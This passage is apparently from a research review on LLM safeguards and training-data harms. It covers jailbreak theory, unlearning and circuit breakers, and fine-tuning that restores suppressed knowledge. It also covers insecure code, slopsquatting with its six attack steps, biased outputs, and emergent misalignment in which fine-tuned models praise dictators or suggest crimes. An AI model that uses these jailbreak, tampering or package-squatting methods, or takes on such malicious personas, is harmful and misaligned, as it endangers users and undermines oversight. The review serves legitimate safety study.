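sentences can then bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, odds of 3 to 1 per sentence ($\beta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to ten sentences.

The same mathematics shows what makes an attack harder. Fixed instructions to behave well, placed before the user's text, raise the guaranteed length roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's good replies count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more. If the developer generates 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length in the example rises by about four sentences.

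The blend is a weak assumption by itself, since any probability distribution can be split into two parts this way. The result depends on the bad part staying bad after every prompt, and on each new sentence still separating it from the good part. Suppose the evidence weakens, so that the first sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by 3, the next by the square root of 3, and so on, with the logarithm of the multiplier halving each time. Together, the sentences can multiply the odds by at most 9, so a bad part that starts at 0.1% never gets beyond 0.9%. Wolf and colleagues show that the attack still works when the evidence weakens gradually to some extent, but it can't work when the evidence weakens this fast.

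Training could plausibly produce such weakening. If a model learns from many examples in which an assistant stays good after pages of hostile text, hostile text stops being strong evidence against the good part. The argument also treats the prompt as a sample of the model's own kind of writing, but chat models learn to treat the user's words as someone else's.

The experiments support the mechanism more than the exact assumptions. Nobody can isolate the bad part of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model, to behave badly and used it to write the prompts. About three of its sentences were enough to make the original model behave badly too, and instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. In this pair of models $\beta$ was about 20, so a typical sentence was hundreds of millions of times more likely under the bad model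 than under the other. A copy trained to show a single trait is probably much easier to distinguish from a well-behaved model than any bad part that occurs naturally.

Wolf and colleagues also estimated that $\beta$ was a fifth as large for a model without safety training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt.

The traits in these experiments were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which require no expertise. The limits of the argument matter more for weapons, because the argument concerns how a model behaves, not what it can do. A bad part of the model might give instructions for growing a pathogen, but they will be wrong if the weights don't contain the knowledge.

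### Unlearning

Unlearning means trying to change a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or ability. Li and colleagues developed CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which works on the model's activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the activations are the numbers each layer passes to the next. They can contain information about a text's subject even if that information never appears in the output.

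CUT first runs the original model on two short texts, which tell it that it is a novice or an expert in, for example, bioterrorism. Subtracting the activations for the expert text from those for the novice text gives a direction, $h$, that should point towards ignorance. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce two quantities:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \left\| M_{\text{new}}(x_f) - \left(M_{\text{old}}(x_f) + c\,h\right) \right\|^2$$

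$$L_{\text{retain}} = \left\| M_{\text{new}}(x_r) - M_{\text{old}}(x_r) \right\|^2$$

Here $M_{\text{old}}$ and $M_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the original and the changed model at a chosen layer, and $c$ sets how far to push. Li and colleagues used biology papers from PubMed and security documents from GitHub as the forget texts, $x_f$, and general text from Wikipedia as the retain texts, $x_r$. The forget loss moves the activations for hazardous text toward those of a novice, and the retain loss keeps the activations for other text where they were.

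Li and colleagues checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer intrusion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

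Overall MMLU scores changed little, but scores in the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security fell sharply, so the method also removed knowledge that a medical student or a network administrator needs. This loss is hard to avoid when the forget domain (the subject to remove) and the retain domain (the subjects to keep) share most of their vocabulary. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

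They also checked whether the knowledge was merely hidden. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the changed model's activations did little better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi-34B to answer two test questions in fewer than 50 steps, but the changed model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

The gibberish suggests that CUT disrupted the model more than it made it ignorant, because a novice would give a fluent wrong answer. The classifiers could find only information that a weighted sum can pick out. Li and colleagues adjusted the weights of only three neighbouring layers. They acknowledge that CUT does not stop people from restoring the knowledge in an open-weight model.

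### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

Circuit breaking also changes activations, but it makes them unlike the original ones instead of moving them towards a novice's. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe how it works. On harmless text, training keeps the activations close to those of the original model. On harmful text, it turns them until they are at right angles to the original ones. Researchers measure the angle between two lists of activations, $a$ and $b$, by its cosine:

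$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a layer originally produced the activations (3, 4), then (−4, 3) would satisfy the circuit breaker, since $3 \times (-4) + 4 \times 3 = 0$. Later layers learned to work with the original pattern and can't make much use of the new one. The method aims to scramble the model's processing as soon as the model begins to deal with harmful material, so unlike refusal training, it doesn't depend on the first words of the answer.

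Circuit breaking usually leaves the original weights alone and adds small adapters to them. In the version that O'Brien and colleagues used, the adapters sit at six layers. An adapter adds to a large table of weights, $W$, the product of two much thinner tables, $B$ and $A$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter that is 16 numbers wide has only about 131,000, or 0.8% of that. The method therefore needs few computing resources, but an equally small change, $-BA$, would restore the original model completely. Someone who has only the changed weights doesn't know $B$ and $A$, but can use fine-tuning to look for a change that has much the same effect.

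Latent adversarial training prepares the model for interference with its activations. At each training step, a search procedure looks for a small disturbance, $\delta$, that makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta; x, \delta)\right]$$

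The loss $L$ is high if the model misbehaves on the text $x$, and $\rho$ limits the size of the disturbance. The idea is that many jailbreaks and weight changes have to act through the activations, so a defence there may cover attacks that nobody has described yet. The defence can also bring out abilities that the model doesn't show on ordinary prompts and train against them.

Latent adversarial training protects only against disturbances like those its search finds. O'Brien and colleagues ran four search steps for each training step, but an attacker can search for much longer and can exceed the limit $\rho$. When they added latent adversarial training to circuit breaking, the model resisted some prompt-based attacks better, but overall circuit breaking performed about equally well with and without it.

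### How quickly suppressed knowledge returns

Tamper resistance is the amount of work it takes to undo a safeguard by changing a model's weights or activations. It is low for the safeguards that developers apply after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier tests and concluded that people could consistently undo the existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, often far fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after one batch of text. In 2026 Rathi and Radford cited studies in which unlearning still failed after "just a few steps" of fine-tuning by an attacker.

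Fine-tuning on biology papers would teach any model some biology, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the model had retained the knowledge. Fast recovery is one sign that it had. When O'Brien and colleagues kept the relevant documents out of pretraining, their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this kind of fine-tuning attack, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

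Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a more direct test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They fine-tuned an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested it on other facts that can't be worked out from the first set. The model regained most of its original accuracy on these other facts, so they must have survived in the weights.

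A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes how a model uses its abilities much more than the abilities themselves. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who describe the typical result of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Suppression methods are forms of fine-tuning, and a little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

A developer that sells fine-tuning through an API can partly defend against this by inspecting the data that customers submit. Li and colleagues also suggest applying unlearning again after fine-tuning, before the customer can use the model. With an open-weight model, one person who restores the knowledge can share the altered copy, and the developer can't recall it.

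Rathi and Radford conclude that it is extremely hard to remove an ability once a base model has it. This is a fair summary of the attempts so far, but it doesn't prove that removal is impossible. They also mention a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that trained a new model from random weights to imitate an unlearned one. The result could match a model trained only on harmless data. The new model copies what the unlearned model does without inheriting its weights, which still contained the suppressed knowledge. This method requires a second training run.

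## Insecure code, invented packages and prejudice learned from ordinary text

Models can write insecure code without being asked to, whereas a user has to ask for help with a pathogen. For example, a programmer requests a login page and gets one that works but has a flaw common to many login pages in the training data. For similar reasons, models recommend software that doesn't exist and judge people by their dialect. Nobody tampered with the data in these cases, but an attacker can still exploit what the model learned.

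### How a flaw gets from the web into a model

In 2010 someone posted a few lines of JavaScript on GitHub that run a simple web server. The server sends visitors files from a public folder, which it finds by joining the folder's location to the path in each request. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so an attacker can put several pairs in a request to leave the public folder and read private files elsewhere on the machine, an attack known as path traversal.

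Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced the history of this code. Commenters on GitHub warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others insisted the code was safe, in one case after testing it. They had probably used a web browser, which removes the dots before sending the request, while an attacker can use a program that leaves them in. The code spread to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and to several programming courses. Akhoundali and colleagues found exploitable versions in 1,756 public projects.

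They then asked popular chatbots to write such a server, and 76 of the 80 resulting programs were vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 were still vulnerable. The chatbots, which included GPT-3.5, are old now, but models still learn the usual continuation, which here contained the flaw. The few correct warnings probably made little difference because they appeared beside replies that contradicted them.

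Flaws are common even in code from popular projects. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran an automatic scanner on 113,811 Python functions from a public training set, and it flagged 6,965 (about 6%). Some of these were false alarms, and the scanner must also have missed some flaws. Xia and Alalfi then trained one copy of a small model on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones. When asked to look up a user in a database, the first copy wrote code that pasted the username straight into the database command, while the second used placeholders. This comparison is direct, but it is very weak evidence because there were only five test tasks and most of the output was too broken to judge.

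Training data can also contain old versions of files with flaws that the project has since fixed. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), a study of open code datasets, proposes replacing these files with their newer versions. It also reports that selecting projects by popularity, a common way to improve the data, appears ineffective.

### From Copilot to coding agents

The first large study of this problem tested GitHub's Copilot, which in 2021 suggested a few lines of code at a time. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could introduce a well-known flaw. Copilot's suggestions turned these into 1,689 complete programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. For example, it suggested protecting passwords with methods that were once good practice but no longer are.

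Copilot also gave each suggestion a confidence score. Its top suggestions were vulnerable 39% of the time, compared with 41% for all suggestions, so choosing the highest-scoring one hardly helped. The score reflected how probable the text was, so a common mistake can score highly.

Today's agents write whole programs, and most of these work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are also secure, using 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the affected code from the project and described what it should do, without mentioning security. The agent had to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

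The best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of the tasks. The researchers also repeated the test with four of the other agents after adding one sentence that asked for secure code:

| Agent | Working code | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
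| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's score, so this agent could often write the secure version but didn't do so unasked. Pretraining may explain this in the same way it explains the unsafe database command, since most requests for code on the web don't mention security and many of the answers don't address it.

These percentages are much worse than in everyday programming, because the researchers chose places where a real project had already gone wrong and favoured the harder cases. Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tasks and was also tested on them, although it ranked in the middle.

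Some failures had causes other than bad habits in the training data. The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts succeeded, because good code of this kind includes the necessary checks. They succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts where the program had to keep certain information from its users. The task description didn't say which information, so the agent had to think about how people would use and attack the program.

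Other failures came from memorised text. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 reproduced it word for word more often than any other agent. Most of the tasks came from public projects, where this kind of failure is more likely than in a company's private software.

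Agents also copy flaws from the code they work on. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required the same missing piece of code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one task and insecure in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known vulnerability in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

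The flaw in these cases comes from the prompt, but the tendency to copy it probably comes from pretraining, where predicting the next line well requires matching the lines around it. More knowledge of security may not be enough to change this. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time.

Sun and colleagues cite Google's claim that agents write 75% of its new code. As agents' code reaches public projects, later models will train on it and may repeat its flaws. Repeated flaws also help attackers, who can look for the same mistake in many places. Akhoundali and colleagues showed how easy this is by writing a program that searched GitHub for the path traversal flaw, ran each project it found and attacked it automatically.

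### Packages that do not exist

Programmers rarely write all of their software themselves. They install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A short command with the package's name downloads it, and the installation can immediately run code from the package.

Models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, which came with a package called huggingface_hub. Many tools have the same name as their package, so a model that has often seen the tool's name and thousands of installation commands in its training data may well combine the two patterns and suggest installing huggingface-cli, a package that didn't exist.

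An attacker can register the invented name, which is known as slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, breaks the attack down into six steps:

1. The attacker asks one or more models a large number of programming questions and notes which of the recommended packages don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of these names.
3. A programmer later asks the same model, or a similar one, for code.
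4. The model's answer includes the invented name.
5. The programmer's computer finds the name in the registry and installs the package.
6. The attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or alter the model. Anyone with an e-mail address can publish on PyPI and npm, which don't review first uploads. Churilov estimates that querying models at the scale of his study costs about $1,160. But the attack works only if the model gives the programmer a name that the attacker has already seen.

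Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent packages. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from the installation commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then checked the names against complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

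Of the 2.23 million packages that the models recommended, 440,445 didn't exist, and these had 205,474 different names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, compared with 21.7% for open models.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had led a model to invent a package and asked each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same invented name all ten times, and in 39% it never gave that name again. An attacker can therefore ask each question a few times and keep the invented names that recur. Restricting the model to its more probable tokens didn't help, because the names it repeatedly invents are the probable ones.

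Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model among the five, was no worse than the others. All five invented the same 104 package names, among others, so one malicious package could reach the customers of several companies. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher, mostly because they counted correct code as wrong when a package's name in the code differed from its name in the registry.

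Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some with fewer than two billion weights, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Giving the models relevant documents reduced this to 11.5%. Many people run small models on their own computers to keep their code private, and may not realise they are taking this risk.

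A package's existence doesn't prove that it is the right one. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of locally run models, an automatic classifier flagged 179 package recommendations as invented, but about half of those names were on PyPI. The study describes these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. That label is probably too harsh, because the classifier judged the packages by their descriptions and similar data, and the list includes taskgraph, the name of a Mozilla project. Still, a programmer who checks only that a name exists would accept all the packages in that half, including any malicious ones.

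### Who registers the invented names

In the best-known case, an experiment in early 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package called huggingface-cli after several models had recommended a package by that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. According to Aikido, a security company, Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Some downloads of any package come from automatic copying by other services, so probably far fewer people followed the models' advice.

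In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido found that an invented package name, react-codeshift, had spread without anyone planting it. AI agents were trying to run the package, and Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. Agents make the attack easier because they can install a package without a programmer checking its name. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, July 2026) reported that researchers had used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

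Criminals don't seem to have adopted the method widely. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months after collecting them and found that people had registered 25, or about 1%. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people who chose the name independently. He had also accidentally made the list of shared names public for six months. This led to no detectable rise in registrations, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

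The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had once contained malware and that the registries had since removed. The training data may mention such packages long after their removal. Lists of approved packages can block both these packages and newly registered names.

### Political words and the security of code

Words irrelevant to a programming task can also change how secure the code is. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only how the instructions described the customer, for example as a financial institution based in Tibet. The model attempted each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, producing 30,250 answers. Another language model graded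 their security.

With no customer description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Code was also significantly less secure when the description mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has banned. The model refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after it had planned a full answer in its reasoning.

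CrowdStrike sells security software and benefits when companies worry about AI tools, so an independent replication would be valuable. Each version of the description was tested with 250 answers, and even if the true rate were always 19%, the highest of 121 results could reach about 25% by chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the effects concerned subjects that are sensitive in China. The grading model judged 91% of a sample of 85 answers correctly, but CrowdStrike doesn't report hiding the customer's identity from it, so it may have graded answers for some customers more strictly than for others. CrowdStrike gives the Western models' vulnerability rates only for descriptions without the political words, so readers can't tell whether the effect is peculiar to DeepSeek.

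If the effect is real, it could have several causes. DeepSeek might have trained the model to sabotage certain customers, but CrowdStrike considers this unlikely. It suggests instead that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line, as Chinese law requires, and that the model came to associate these groups with something bad and then behaved badly when their names came up. This would resemble emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. A simpler possibility, given the high refusal rate, is that a model that strongly tends to refuse may also do a worse job when it answers.

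Pretraining could also be the cause, if the web pages that mention these groups contain more amateur code. CrowdStrike's follow-up test is some evidence against this, because the model wrote much worse code for a Uyghur community website than for a football fan club, even though a fan club is no more professional a customer. A better test would be to repeat the experiment on R1's base model, whose weights are also public. If the base model showed the same effect, DeepSeek's post-training couldn't be the cause.

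### Prejudice against a dialect

A person's dialect should not affect a hiring decision. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it affects how language models judge people. The researchers used short texts in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In one set, each pair of texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 what the writer was like, and measured the probabilities of different adjectives.

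The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". Their associations were more negative than any stereotypes about Black people that psychologists had recorded in surveys of Americans since 1933. When asked directly about Black people, however, GPT-4 favoured words such as "intelligent" and "passionate".

The hidden associations also affected the models' decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

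Pretraining can produce such associations even if the data contains no openly racist sentences. If people on the web mock a dialect or quote it mainly in stories about crime, a model must learn the association to predict that text well. Post-training removes only part of it. Hofmann and colleagues found that open stereotypes were weaker in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, than in GPT-3, but hidden ones were not. A plausible reason is that a person who rates answers can easily spot an insult, but can't see that the same model would have offered a better job to someone who wrote differently. Larger models also had weaker open stereotypes but stronger hidden ones.

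Later studies found the same gap with other groups and cues. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudice. The models did well when asked directly about stereotypes, but still showed stereotypes when they had to pair words or choose between two people. For example, GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with white-sounding names as supervisors and other candidates for clerical work.

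Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, compared seven regional dialects with standard German. Every model they tested linked the dialects to negative traits and made decisions that disadvantaged their speakers. Unlike in the American study, the prejudice was stronger when the prompt explicitly described someone as a dialect speaker. Developers may have trained their models to avoid open prejudice against Black Americans but not against speakers of German dialects.

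## Harmful characters learned from text, and how narrow training brings them out

A model that has learned how different people write can write like any of them. To predict a thriller well, it has to assign high probability to threats when the villain speaks and to pleas when the victim does. To predict posts on a medical forum, it has to distinguish a careful nurse from a crank. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the resulting patterns "personas", some helpful and honest, others careless or misleading.

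*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this into the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. A chatbot's user is then talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. If this is right, the harmful characters remain in the weights after post-training, much as dangerous knowledge does after refusal training.

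The hypothesis also suggests how a little bad data could do wide damage. Suppose a fine-tuning example contains a dangerous piece of medical advice. For simplicity, say that a malicious character would give this advice with a probability of 0.5 and the assistant with a probability of 0.001. If the malicious character has a share $w$ in the model's answers, the probability of the advice is

$$0.5\,w + 0.001\,(1-w)$$

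With $w = 0.001$, this probability is about 0.0015 and the loss is 6.5. With $w = 0.9$, the loss is 0.8. Training can therefore remove most of the loss just by raising $w$, but $w$ also affects the model's answers about money, politics and everything else.

Training could reduce the loss just as much by teaching the assistant to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave well. The hypothesis is therefore correct only if the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found that it is.

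### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for enslaving humans when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) and several other papers describe the experiment.

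The test questions were open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The fine-tuned model behaved acceptably most of the time, and the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions.

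Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. In another control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user request it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was nearly the same, the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Training seems to bring out whichever character fits the data, which is probably a malicious one when someone slips flaws into a stranger's program and a teacher when someone writes them for a class.

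This control may not work on smaller models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, the versions fine-tuned on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and those fine-tuned on the educational data gave 4.5 to 8.0%. Only a more sensitive measurement, taken at the first training step, showed the expected difference. That step raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more with the insecure code than with the educational data, and the gap was about 7% of the effect common to both.

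Emergent misalignment doesn't require training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and it is also harder to catch by reading the data.

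Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and can't describe a malicious character in detail, they infer that the training draws on something the model already contains. After this training, the reasoning that o3-mini writes before answering sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role that people use in jailbreaks.

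*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. To test whether such training matters, Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as versions that had been trained to refuse, so the loss of refusals can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI had trained this version to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have eroded that training.

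### Sparse autoencoders and steering

If a malicious character exists inside a model, it should be possible to find it in the model's activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because most of them take part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

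$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $a_i$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sum is close to $h$ while nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. One dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts on which it is most active.

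They can then compare a model before and after fine-tuning, or compare a copy trained on bad data with one trained on good data. They give both models the same prompts, average each feature's activity and subtract:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{bad}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{reference}}$$

A feature with a large $\Delta_i$ may be a cause of the misalignment or merely a by-product. Steering separates the two possibilities. While the model is writing, the researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to its activations:

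$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

With $h = (2, 1)$ and $d = (0, 1)$, setting $\alpha = 3$ strengthens the feature, giving $(2, 4)$, and setting $\alpha = -1$ removes it, giving $(2, 0)$. If strengthening the feature makes a well-behaved model misbehave and weakening it makes a misaligned model behave, the feature is a cause of the misbehavior. Researchers have to limit $\alpha$, because a large enough change in any direction turns the output into nonsense.

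Wang and colleagues built a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

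Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features associated with the assistant. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), the feature that weakened most was especially active at the marker that opens each assistant message. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned version of the model, without making the answers incoherent. Many of the features that restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when weakened in the original model. This suggests that the malicious features drive the misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

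A small amount of good data can reverse this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all the misalignment. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. This quick recovery fits the idea that training selects among characters the model has already learned. It also suggests that the malicious character is still in the weights and that more bad data could bring it back.

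### Villains on the web

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of web text behind these features. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, using 5,400 examples for each subject. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice. They then picked 126 features by comparing activations and reading descriptions of what each feature responds to. When they strengthened each feature on its own in a well-behaved model, 25 of the 126 produced misalignment.

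| Model | Misaligned after fine-tuning, by subject | Misaligned after steering with the strongest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% |

As a control, they steered three of the models with random features from the same lists, which almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. This suggests that the effect depends on which features are steered. The 62% is less dramatic than it looks because it is the best result from several steering strengths, and because the feature activates on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. Strengthening it may partly amount to asking the model to play a villain, and the model did sometimes add that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical.

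To trace the features to their possible sources, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by each feature's average activity. The top documents included fan-site descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports by vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence. Sarcasm features responded to mocking blog posts on many subjects. Much of this text is harmless in itself, and an account of abuse may be valuable to other victims. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the million documents show only what kind of text is likely to have shaped the features.

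Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such stories did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, though it might be expected to if the stories produce the malicious character. For three of the features, they selected up to 1,000 of the documents, removed web clutter while keeping the wording close to the original, and paired each document with a question it could answer. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

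They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on this synthetic data did cause misalignment, with up to 10.8% misaligned answers and only 5% incoherent ones. In Gemma 3, pairs inspired by the selected documents produced 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random documents.

These results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that training on enough text about villains makes a model villainous. They are compatible with the version in which a model learns the character in pretraining and later training determines whether the assistant plays it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning links a character the model already knows to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers do this efficiently because they look like what an assistant would write. This is plausible, but they proposed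 it after seeing the result. A fan-site page is also a strange answer to any question, so the models trained on those pages may mainly have learned to write like web pages.

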